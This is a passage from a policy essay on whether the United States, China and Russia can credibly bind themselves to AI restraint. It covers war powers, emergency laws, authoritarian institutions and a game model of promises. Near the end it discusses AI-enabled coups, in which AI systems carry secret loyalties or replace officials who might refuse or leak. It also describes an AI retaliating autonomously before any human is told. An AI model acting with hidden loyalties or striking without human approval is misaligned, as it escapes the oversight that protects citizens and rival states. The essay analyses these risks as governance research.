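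In June, July and September the House voted to end American involvement in the Iran war. The Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution of this kind. Such a resolution does not go to the president. The 1973 law requires him to obey it, but the Chadha ruling on legislative vetoes put that clause in serious doubt. The White House called the measure unconstitutional, according to ETV Bharat's *US Congress Passes Symbolic Iran War Rebuke To Trump* (2026), and Trump ignored it. A joint resolution would avoid the constitutional problem, but a president can veto it, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

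Senators were also easy to pressure. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that a separate effort failed the day after the June vote, when key Republicans changed their votes after a tense lunch with Trump. In November, after an election in which the war had badly hurt Republicans, the Senate still voted down the House's latest resolution.

Anderson nevertheless thinks the law restrains presidents a little. They claim to comply with it rather than openly defy it, partly because courts look less favorably on a president who defies a statute, and partly because a long war needs money from Congress. The missed deadline also gives lawmakers in the president's party a respectable reason to break with him. Senator Susan Collins first voted against the war on the eve of the deadline, calling the limit "not a suggestion, it is a requirement", as WGCU's *Trump says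 deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) quoted her.

Congress may still be able to restrain the war with Iran by withholding money, though its resolutions have not done so. It ended funding for American fighting in Indochina in 1973 and for operations in Somalia from 1994. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Democrats have proposed barring the Pentagon from spending on operations against Iran without authorisation. Common Dreams' *Warren Says 'Not One More Penny' for Trump's Illegal Iran War* lists exceptions for defence against attack and for intelligence work. The threat is serious because the war is expensive, having cost about $38 billion by August, according to the Congressional Budget Office. But an afternoon's cyberattack using existing computers would be over before Congress could withhold money, and long before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day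 limit.

### Emergencies that don't end

Some statutes authorise their own suspension in an emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared emergency since 1933. A president who declares an emergency must publish the declaration and say which special powers he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

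The limits in the National Emergencies Act have not worked as intended. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and by the end of 2025 presidents had renewed it 46 times. More than 40 emergencies were in force that year. For decades, Congress ignored its duty to review them. The Act originally let both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but after the Chadha ruling Congress amended it to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

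In February 2019, after Congress gave him about $1.4 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for a border wall, Trump declared an emergency and claimed $3.6 billion from military construction. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, but he vetoed both resolutions, so it lasted until Biden took office.

Judges seldom ask whether an emergency is real. In November 2026 a federal judge upheld Trump's power to use emergency sanctions against judges of the International Criminal Court. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that the federal judge called the sanctions a departure from American tradition that his court was "not free to second-guess". Trump lost the tariff case because the emergency law he cited did not cover tariffs. An AI statute that allowed suspension in an emergency would therefore offer less protection than one with no emergency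 clause.

In 1969, Congress restricted how the military transports, tests and disposes of lethal chemical and biological agents, but it let the president suspend the law during any national emergency he declares. If an AI law contained the same clause, the president could release himself from its restrictions at any time by declaring a national emergency.

### Law, politics and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can list every emergency in advance or specify what each will require. Someone must therefore judge when normal rules no longer apply, and that person holds the real power in the state, whatever the constitution provides. If Schmitt is right, a state relying on another's promise of AI restraint should care less about the wording of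 the legal limit than about who can suspend it.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule apply some of Schmitt's ideas to the United States in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislators and judges react too slowly and know too little to control a modern president, and that laws such as the War Powers Resolution have largely failed. In their view, politics restrains the president instead, because he needs votes, public support and a reputation for honesty. A president who wants to be trusted may therefore limit himself voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party.

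The cases partly support them. The War Powers Resolution did not end the Iran war, whereas the president's party lost control of Congress because the war was unpopular. But the legal objection made senior officials ready to resign in 2004, and a legal deadline changed Collins's vote. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith argued that lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and courts together restrained presidents after 2001 more than critics recognised. Law seems to have worked together with politics by giving officials and voters a standard for judging the president.

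Even if Posner and Vermeule are right, B has reason to worry, because a president has a stronger reason to earn his voters' trust than to earn B's.

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), accept that emergencies need special powers but think that institutions can regulate them. Their classical model is the Roman republic, where the Senate asked the consuls to appoint a dictator, who served for at most six months and could not change the constitution. One body declared the emergency and someone else used the powers, which were meant to restore the normal order. Modern democracies more often grant temporary powers by ordinary statute, and these powers can easily become permanent. The National Emergencies Act lacks the central feature of the Roman model, because the president declares the emergency, uses the powers and decides whether to renew them.

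Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have studied emergency rules across many countries, note in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They found that the more powers a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. The explanation they find most plausible is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Where an emergency was easier to declare, basic rights suffered more afterwards. In an earlier study of terrorism, they found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, which fits Posner and Vermeule's view. These are statistical associations about how governments treat their own people, but they suggest that how easily a government can declare an emergency affects what it does next, contrary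 to Schmitt's view that constitutional wording matters little.

### The easiest way round an AI limit

An emergency declaration would be a poor way to hide an AI attack, because the law requires the president to publish it, and B could read it and prepare. A narrow definition would be more useful after the attack became known, when the administration could say that nobody had exchanged fire. Ignoring the statute without legal cover would expose everyone involved to prosecution by a later government, unless the president pardoned them.

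A secret legal reinterpretation avoids most of these difficulties because it needs only a few lawyers and protects the officials who act on it. The torture memo stayed secret for 22 months, whereas an AI attack might take hours and decide a war within weeks.

Secrets are also easier to keep when fewer people know them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about an illegal programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure that year is about 95 per cent if 3,000 people know, and about 5 per cent if 50 do. Running prisons or tapping telephone networks takes many people, and AI may replace some of the officials who would otherwise have to be told.

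Congress could make secret reinterpretation harder. A statute could require the executive to send the defence and intelligence committees any legal opinion narrowing the statute, and delay the opinion's effect until they had held it for a set period. It could also prevent officials from defending their actions by relying on an opinion Congress had not received. A 2015 law provides a partial precedent by requiring the government to publish or summarise significant rulings of the surveillance court. A president might claim the Constitution lets him disregard such a rule, as the Office of Legal Counsel did over Open Skies. He would then need lawyers willing to sign a second secret opinion, and in 2004 Comey and Ashcroft refused to sign.

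## Self-binding by authoritarian states

Comey and Ashcroft could refuse to sign because they risked only their careers. An official who defies an authoritarian ruler may go to prison, and the ruler may control the courts, the press and the elections that would otherwise punish him for breaking the law. Whether such a ruler can bind himself matters for any agreement on AI, because China and Russia would also have to make promises, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe them.

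A ruler who does not face free elections still needs generals, party officials or relatives to keep him in power. He must be able to make them promises, and political scientists have studied what makes those promises believable.

### Promises to supporters

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models when a ruler will pay the captains he needs to fight off challengers. The captains fight because they expect a reward, but after each victory the ruler would rather keep the money.

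1. The ruler collects an income for as long as he holds power, and challengers appear at random.
2. If he pays his captains, they fight for him, and he has some chance of surviving each challenge.
3. The captains meet regularly at his court. If he cheats one of them, the others find out and stop supporting him. He then keeps the whole income until the next challenger arrives and defeats him.
4. He therefore pays only if a smaller income that is likely to last longer is worth more to him than the whole income until the next challenge.

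The condition holds if the captains' total pay is at most a share λp/(λ + δ) of the ruler's income, where λ is the expected number of challenges a year, p is his chance of surviving each one and δ is the yearly rate at which he discounts the future. The share he can credibly promise therefore falls as he expects fewer challenges. With invented numbers, a ruler who expects a challenge every five years, has an even chance of surviving it and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year can credibly promise 40 per cent of his income. If he expects a challenge only every fifty years, he can promise about 14 per cent.

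Without a court, each captain knows only how the ruler treats him, so the ruler can cheat captains one at a time. Myerson shows that such a ruler would be better off with more captains than he can credibly promise to pay. A court lets him make that promise credible.

The model assumes that a ruler with no captains always loses a challenge. If automated weapons gave him a 30 per cent chance of surviving each challenge alone, the share he could credibly promise in the first example would fall from 40 per cent to about 21 per cent.

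Parties and legislatures can serve the same purpose as Myerson's court. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that these institutions reduce the secrecy that makes a dictator's allies suspicious, but only while the allies could credibly rebel. According to *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, legislatures and courts tend to serve whoever appoints their members, so a dictator does better to let a ruling party control access to government jobs. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer, in *Investment without Democracy* (2011), argue that party members who can organise among themselves can punish a ruler who seizes their property. They use this to explain why private investment grew in China after Mao Zedong's death.

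Jennifer Gandhi's *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (2008) found faster economic growth in dictatorships with legislatures and parties, but faster growth does not show that these institutions restrained anyone. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that they restrain a leader only if they give other elites real power within the state, making those elites potential challengers. According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), evidence that legislatures help autocrats make credible promises to insiders is limited, partly because nobody can measure power-sharing directly.

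### Foreigners have no seat at court

A ruler who always pays his captains may still cheat a rival state. The captains can desert him if he cheats them, but the rival state has no support to withdraw. The captains might also share in whatever he took from the rival, and then they would have no reason to punish him, even though they are best able to do so.

Foreign investors are closer to B's position than the captains are. In *What good is a fake legislature*, Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth asked whether authoritarian legislatures protect foreign investors from governments that might seize their property. In 2011 they surveyed investors online with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the part of the World Bank that insures against political risk. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent thought such legislatures increased the risk of seizure and 1 per cent thought they reduced it (*Do Investors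 Know About or Care About Legislatures in Authoritarian Countries?*, 2014). When Jensen raised the subject in interviews with investors and insurers, most responded with surprise or laughter.

Insurers' prices showed the same pattern. Countries with multiparty legislatures had no better ratings for the risk of seizure, but they had stronger laws protecting outside shareholders from managers who might divert profits to themselves. *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk* (2013) argues that this is because a legislature gives private interests a place to bargain with each other. The legislature protected investors from other businessmen without reducing the ruler's power.

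*Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* found that, among autocracies with oil industries, having a legislature was associated with a lower risk of nationalisation, except in personalist regimes, where one leader dominates the state. In those regimes, it was associated with a higher risk.

A ruler's need to satisfy people at home can make his foreign promises less steady. *Domestic Uncertainty and Flexible Policy Formation in Authoritarian Regimes* (Hummel 2014) examines how five Central Asian states shared rivers between 2000 and 2010. Cooperation over water helps some regions of a country and hurts others, so a leader who is unsure where the next challenge will come from wants to be able to change which regions he favors. Pairs of countries with less secure leaders moved in and out of cooperation more often. Turkmenistan, the most firmly established autocracy of the five, had some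 of the steadiest arrangements. This runs against Myerson's result for supporters, since more secure rulers kept more stable agreements with foreigners.

Some findings suggest that domestic constraints do help outsiders. In the newsletter that carried Hummel's essay, Alexandros Tokhi argued that Middle Eastern autocracies were more likely to comply with treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons when lasting institutions constrained their leaders. Of these studies, this is the closest to a promise about AI weapons, but leaders who already meant to comply may also be the ones who tolerate constraints. *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation* (Mazumder, 2017) found that autocracies more central to the network of trade agreements started fewer military disputes. If trade caused this restraint, much of the constraint came from foreign governments rather than domestic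 institutions.

### Which autocracies can tie their hands

In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that a small elite can punish a leader for an empty threat as effectively as an electorate can. Members of the elite must be able to coordinate and have something to gain by removing him, and foreign governments must be able to see the danger he faces. A leader who personally controls the security services and senior appointments can prevent these conditions from being met. Nikita Khrushchev did not have that control, and in 1964 his colleagues secured the KGB's support before removing him. Most of them kept their posts. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo.

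Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. She looked at whether the target responded with military action, reasoning that a target is less likely to resist a threat it believes. The estimates below account for differences in military strength, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Chance that the target resisted |
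|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | About 44% |
| Personalist regime | About 48% |

On these figures, a single-party state can make threats as credibly as a democracy. The working paper *Keep Your Enemies Closer* concluded that competition for legislative seats matters more to a threat's credibility than whether the state is a democracy. Both results depend on the kind of dispute records that Downes and Sechser criticised for containing few real threats. Neither result shows whether promises of restraint are credible, since a politburo that would remove a leader for backing down from a threat might promote the general who planned a successful attack that broke a promise.

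Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez's *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014) used millions of news reports, sorted by computer into friendly and hostile acts between governments from 1990 to 2004. Single-party regimes cooperated more than other autocracies. Mattes and Rodríguez attributed this to leaders who answered to others, found it harder to change policy and governed more openly. But signing a trade deal or hosting a delegation counts as cooperation in such data, so the result is weak evidence of whether these states keep a promise once they have reason to break it.

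### Nationalist protest

Citizens of an autocracy can also make it harder for their government to back down, if it lets them protest. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* (2014) examines how China's government handles demonstrations against other countries. A crowd that gathers to denounce Japan or the United States may turn on the Communist Party if it thinks the party is being weak, and the longer the protest lasts, the more dangerous it is to stop. Allowing a protest therefore makes concessions riskier for the government, and foreign diplomats can see this.

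Weiss contrasts two crises between China and the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese authorities let students besiege American diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the authorities kept students off the streets, and the two governments settled the matter within two weeks. Weiss reads the first decision as a sign of resolve and the second as a sign that Beijing wanted good relations.

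The second decision is more relevant to a promise of restraint, because the government accepted some public anger to reassure a foreign state. But it would face that anger whether or not it later kept its promise, so a government that meant to cheat would accept it as readily as an honest one.

Chinese leaders may also have more room to back down than Weiss's argument implies. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China. Respondents disapproved when the government made an explicit threat to use force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. They also approved more of restraint when officials justified it by promising future success, which a government that controls the news can do whenever it likes.

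### Hong Kong

In a 1984 treaty with Britain, the Sino-British Joint Declaration, China promised to let Hong Kong keep its own laws, courts and way of life for 50 years after Britain returned the territory in 1997. In 1990 China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), put these limits on China's power into domestic law by passing the Basic Law, which serves as Hong Kong's constitution.

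Article 18 of the Basic Law allows Beijing to apply national laws in Hong Kong only by listing them in an annex, and only on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the territory's autonomy. Article 23 requires Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. But the Basic Law also lets the National People's Congress amend it and the Congress's Standing Committee interpret it. In 1999, five months after Hong Kong's highest court gave many mainland-born children of residents the right to live there, the committee reinterpreted the relevant articles and undid much of the ruling.

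Hong Kong's government tried to pass the Article 23 laws in 2003 but gave up after about half a million people marched against them. After the much larger protests of 2019, Beijing stepped in, and on 28 May 2020 the NPC voted 2,878 to 1 to have its Standing Committee write a national security law for the territory. The committee passed the law on 30 June, and the authorities published the text only when it took effect at 11 p.m. that day. The law overrides conflicting local laws, lets Hong Kong's chief executive choose which judges may hear security cases, and puts Beijing's new security office in the city outside the jurisdiction of local courts.

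Britain called Beijing's 2020 national security law for Hong Kong a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. China replied that national security had always been Beijing's responsibility, that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the laws the Basic Law required, and that Britain had no say in the territory after 1997. The declaration gives no court the power to settle such disputes. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Britain could do little except offer visas to Hong Kong people with a form of British nationality.

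China's legal arguments for the 2020 national security law have some basis, because the Basic Law leaves matters outside Hong Kong's autonomy to Beijing. The law is much harder to reconcile with Article 23, under which Hong Kong was to legislate on national security "on its own". In either case, Beijing both made the promise and decided what it meant.

The timing also fits the commitment problem. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3 per cent by 2020, so Beijing had much less to lose by alarming businesses there.

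### Laws that follow the leader

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. Amending it takes a two-thirds vote of the National People's Congress (NPC), a threshold like those in democracies. On 11 March 2018, two weeks after the proposal became public, the NPC removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi Jinping began a third term as president in 2023. The change had limited legal effect because the president's power comes mainly from leading the party and the armed forces, and neither post had a formal term limit. But it removed a public sign that the party expected its leaders to step down.

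Weeks classed China as a single-party regime, a type that did well in her estimates of credibility because its elites could remove a leader. Xi has since removed many senior officers, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general on the party commission that commands the armed forces. If Chinese politics now resembles a personalist regime, her statistics on single-party states, which end in 1999, overstate the credibility of China's promises.

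Beijing has also used a statute to make a threat more credible. The Anti-Secession Law, which the NPC passed in March 2005 with no votes against, provides that the state "shall" use non-peaceful means if Taiwan secedes, if major events that would lead to its secession occur, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". A Chinese leader who ignored a formal declaration of independence would now be disregarding a law as well as a policy. But the government and the military commission decide when the conditions are met, and need only report to the Standing Committee afterwards. The law therefore makes it harder for a leader to do nothing after such a declaration, but leaves him free to attack in vaguer cases. It does not promise Taiwan that China will refrain from force if none of the conditions is met.

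Russia shows how a legislature can lose the ability to delay a president's decisions. START II, signed in 1993, waited seven years for approval in the Duma, the lower house, where many members opposed it. In 2000 the Duma voted 298 to 74 to approve the treaty banning nuclear tests. By 2023 such opposition had disappeared. On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The next day both chambers passed the necessary law, which left the decision to resume to the president alone.

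On 5 October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could withdraw its ratification of the test ban treaty to match the United States, which had signed but never ratified it. The Duma passed a bill to do so by 415 votes to none, and Putin signed it on 2 November. Russia said it would not test unless the United States did.

In each case Russia followed the proper procedure and announced what it was doing, which is better for a rival than secret cheating, but the procedure gave the rival very little time. The upper house acted just as quickly on 22 February 2022, when it authorised the use of troops abroad on the day Putin asked, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

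### The case for steadier autocrats

An American president who makes a promise will leave office within eight years, and polarization makes the next president more likely to want to undo it. Xi has led China since 2012 and dealt with three American presidents, and the Communist Party has governed since 1949. A leader who expects to still be in power in ten years has reason to care about his reputation then. If Nieman and Gibler are right that a state's circumstances explain its reliability better than its institutions do, an autocracy in stable circumstances could be as dependable as a democracy.

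China's nuclear policy is its best evidence that it can sustain a promise of restraint. On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Every Chinese leader since has kept the pledge in place, through the Cultural Revolution, a border war with the Soviet Union and several crises over Taiwan. The United States has never made the same promise. India, a democracy, made a similar one after its 1998 tests but added an exception for chemical and biological attacks in 2003. In 2019, its defence minister said the pledge's future would depend on circumstances.

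Critics doubt that China's no-first-use pledge restrains it. No other state can check the pledge, and no published Chinese law would punish a leader who broke it. Chinese strategists have debated whether it would still hold if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. For decades China also had little reason to break it, because its arsenal was small and it would have lost far more than it gained by striking the United States first. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, but East German military records opened after reunification suggested that Warsaw Pact planning had still allowed for early nuclear use. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

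A rival can learn something about what the party wants from sixty years of consistency, but not much about self-binding, since a promise that suits the state that made it needs no enforcement. The harder test has started only recently. American estimates put the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, about three times its size in 2020, and China is building the means to launch on warning of an attack. If China keeps its no-first-use pledge when first use would benefit it more, the argument that steady autocracies can make credible promises will be much stronger.

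### China's limits on its own military AI

China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The military commission that Xi chairs writes the rules for the armed forces and keeps many of them secret, so officers may be working under limits that foreigners don't know about. China's civilian regulations are stricter than America's in some respects, but its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and would not apply to a military targeting system.

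China has offered other states a set of diplomatic positions. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that no one could switch off once they had started and that could learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China has not put this commitment into any published law. In February 2026 China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

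The party may have its own reasons to keep people in charge. It insists on absolute control over the armed forces and would not want a machine to start a war that its leaders had not chosen. But leaders who distrust the army, and have purged so many generals, might prefer software that can't plot against them.

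## When the AI advantage outgrows the domestic penalty

Officers who might turn against a leader limit what he can do, and a government that replaces them with obedient software removes some of that limit. A large lead in AI could therefore make a promise of restraint less credible, both by increasing what the leading state gains from breaking it and by reducing the penalty its leader faces at home for doing so.

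### A penalty at least as large as the gain

Patell and Guest model the problem by adapting Fearon's account of how states show that they are willing to fight. State A expects a decisive strategic advantage, and state B must choose whether to attack before A gets it. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive, and would gain something. Only A knows which. Before B decides, A can make a promise that it will be penalized for breaking.

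Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace in which A leaves its advantage unused is worth 0 to both states. If B attacks first, each loses 3. If B waits and A dominates it, B loses 30. An aggressive A gains 6 by dominating B, minus the domestic penalty if it had promised not to.

If the penalty is 10, an aggressive A would get −4 by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it would keep the promise. B can work this out, so it waits. A state that refused to promise would face an attack and lose 3, so a restrained state and an aggressive one both promise. Patell and Guest show that this outcome is possible only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. A penalty of 10 deters a breach worth 6 but not one worth 60, and progress in AI could raise the gain that far while the law stayed the same.

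Since both kinds of state make the same promise, B cannot tell from the promise which kind it faces. B can still safely wait, because the penalty would stop even an aggressive state. This requires a domestic law strong enough to stop the most aggressive government that might be in power when the advantage arrives, which is a demanding standard.

A restrained state normally can't distinguish itself from an aggressive one by making the promise. If B spared only states that promised, an aggressive state would promise too, because its worst outcome would then be peace, which is better than losing 3 in a war.

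Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive state thinks leaving its advantage unused would be dangerous, because B might later build equally powerful AI. Suppose the state expects to lose 5 that way. If it promised restraint, it would lose 4 by breaking its word or 5 by keeping it, but it would lose only 3 in an immediate war. It therefore refuses to promise, while the restrained state promises, so B knows which to trust. This requires the penalty to exceed the gain from dominance by at least the loss from war, and the danger of leaving the advantage unused to be at least as great as that loss. B still goes to war with the state that refuses.

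This assumes that every breach is penalized. If enforcers discover only half of all breaches, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 5, which is too low to protect even the promise that was worth 6 to break. Protecting it would take a penalty of 12, or 60 if enforcers discovered only one in ten breaches.

### When intentions change

The basic model also assumes that A stays either restrained or aggressive throughout, but A's officials or their aims could change. Patell and Guest add that nobody in government has ever held this much power, so a rival may assume that those who get it will want to use it.

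With the numbers above, B can tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance that A will dominate it, since 10 per cent of 30 equals the 3 it would lose by attacking now. Suppose the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government, and a restrained government has a 4 per cent chance of turning aggressive in each four-year presidential term. That chance is about 8 per cent over two terms and 12 per cent over three, so B would wait if it expected the advantage within two terms but attack if it had to trust A for three.

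A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop one that had only recently become aggressive, so changing intentions are a problem mainly when the penalty is too small. But a change in intentions can also make a penalty inadequate. If a new president valued dominance at 12 instead of 6, the penalty of 10 would no longer deter him. Similarly, if AI made the country far richer, a fine that looked enormous when Congress set it might be trivial by the time anyone had to pay it.

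### Four institutional reforms

Patell and Guest suggest reforms in four areas. They doubt any one would be enough but think several together might reassure a rival.

| Area | Reform | How a president might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| War powers | Require consultation with Congress before using force against a foreign state | Consult at the last moment, or deny that the attack counts as force |
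| Special access programmes | End waived reporting for weapons derived from AI | Develop the weapon outside the Pentagon |
| Usage rules | Set written limits on government AI systems, with audits if anyone removes them | Rewrite the rules, or use a system they don't cover |
| Appointments | Give people with a record of restraint the posts that oversee secret weapons | Replace them |

Consultation has the advantage of coming before an attack, when Congress could still object. Patell and Guest would also tighten the law on covert action. A president who has told only eight congressional leaders about an operation can keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by notifying the eight that extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest suggest ending this option, setting a fixed deadline for late notice, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees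 when an operation might amount to a use of force.

But a duty to consult does not give Congress a veto. Trump kept American forces in the war with Iran after both chambers had voted to end their involvement, so a president might well consult Congress and attack anyway. Some bills would have given Congress a stronger role in starting wars, but Patell and Guest think such bills are much less likely to pass.

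The reform of special access programmes would mainly help enforcers discover a breach. If fuller reporting raised the chance of discovery from one half to nine in ten, the expected penalty would rise from 5 to 9, even though the penalty itself stayed the same. That would be enough to deter the breach worth 6, but not one worth 60.

The usage rules would govern model specifications, which set out how developers want an AI system to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. It could write the same principle into the specifications of government systems, limit access to versions without it, and change the principle only through a public process. Patell and Guest expect the added penalty for getting around such rules to be minor, though not zero. Appointments probably offer the least reassurance,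 because foreigners cannot easily see an official's convictions.

A reform might also frighten the rival it was meant to reassure. If Congress suddenly ended waived reporting for AI weapons, B might conclude that the United States was close to building one. Patell and Guest warn that revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could have the same effect.

Suppose B sees a 10 per cent chance that A is close to a decisive weapon and a 50 per cent chance that A would abuse it, so B puts the risk of domination at 5 per cent. If Congress is three times as likely to pass the reform when such a weapon is close, then once it passes, B should raise the chance that A is close from 10 to 25 per cent. Even if the reform cuts the chance of abuse to 30 per cent, B now puts the risk of domination at 7.5 per cent.

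Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a reform is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. The reform might equally mean that the Pentagon expects something new but less powerful. Congress could reduce the risk further by acting before a decisive weapon was expected, or by ending waived reporting for all secret weapons.

### Collateral and locked weapons

Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative mechanisms that would not depend on American voters or judges. In the first, escrow, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking the promise. If the deposit came back after a fixed time, an aggressive government could wait until then and attack, so Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize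 or destroy them after a breach. A deposit that looks large today might become trivial to a much richer country, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make plentiful, such as historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might try to retake the deposit by force, so the host would have to act as soon as an attack began.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure B only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and no operator could set them off by faking an attack. Patell and Guest think it would be easier to build a weapon that disabled itself on entering a certain country's airspace, because it would only have to determine its own location.

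With automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger damage to American assets, such as a power cut to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and in September 2025 they did return. A false alarm would be much more dangerous if it automatically disabled a country's defences than if it restored sanctions.

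Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these arrangements today. The arrangements also go well beyond a country limiting itself through its own institutions, since they rely on a foreign host or a machine to punish a breach.

### The people who can refuse or leak

The numbers so far are based on a fixed domestic penalty, but the penalty depends on people who are willing to expose a breach or refuse to take part in one. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

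*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation. A leader might fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might also build secret loyalties into its systems, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable ones. The paper is about leaders who seize power at home, but such a leader would also have little reason to fear a domestic penalty for attacking another country.

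A president could escape some of these restraints without a coup. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the practical difficulty of directing almost three million federal employees has always limited presidents more than the Constitution has. Civil servants can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it. Rozenshtein thinks a president could use AI to monitor officials' messages for dissent and check every memo against the president's known preferences.

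AI also reduces the number of people who need to know a secret. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, 20 people can do work that once took 2,000. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing an illegal programme in a given year, as in the earlier illustration, cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20 lowers the yearly chance of exposure from about 86 to 2 per cent. If exposure brings a penalty of 10, the expected penalty falls from 8.6 to 0.2.

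Rozenshtein also imagines an attack that nobody orders at the time. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign military's AI probes the American electricity grid. An American system classifies this as preparation for an attack and strikes back under authority that officials had delegated in advance. Within three minutes, it has shut down the other country's air defences. An officer learns of the operation a minute later, the president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from the news.

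The result is much like the attack on B's radars in the earlier example, except that no president chose to break a promise. Fear of punishment could have influenced only the officials who wrote the delegation, perhaps years before. A law requiring a person to approve each such attack would help, provided the person had time to consider the decision.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI systems that replace officials would, by default, lack human reasons for refusing an illegal order, such as conscience and fear of later prosecution. They also argue that the systems would not leak, because designers would build them to protect government secrets, and that officials might therefore use them for their most controversial work.

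This could take a long time, since governments are slow to adopt software, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. AI might also help the people who enforce limits. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could report abuses to Congress automatically, comply with court orders by design, or allow audits without revealing secrets. But these are research questions, and Rozenshtein points out that a president could veto a law restricting his own use of AI, interpret it narrowly, or use classification to shield his systems from scrutiny.

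### AI that obeys the law

A government could use AI systems that refuse illegal orders instead of relying on people to refuse them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, explains that the proposal draws on the law governing people who act for others. An employee must obey the law even when his employer would profit from breaking it, and an AI agent would have to do the same.

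Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to promises between states. An agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty that the parties had chosen for it to follow. If the government could not remove this limit, the agent would refuse to breach the treaty whether the gain was 6 or 60. Patell and Guest call this kind of commitment a foreclosure guarantee, because it removes the option of dominating the rival rather than attaching a penalty to that option.

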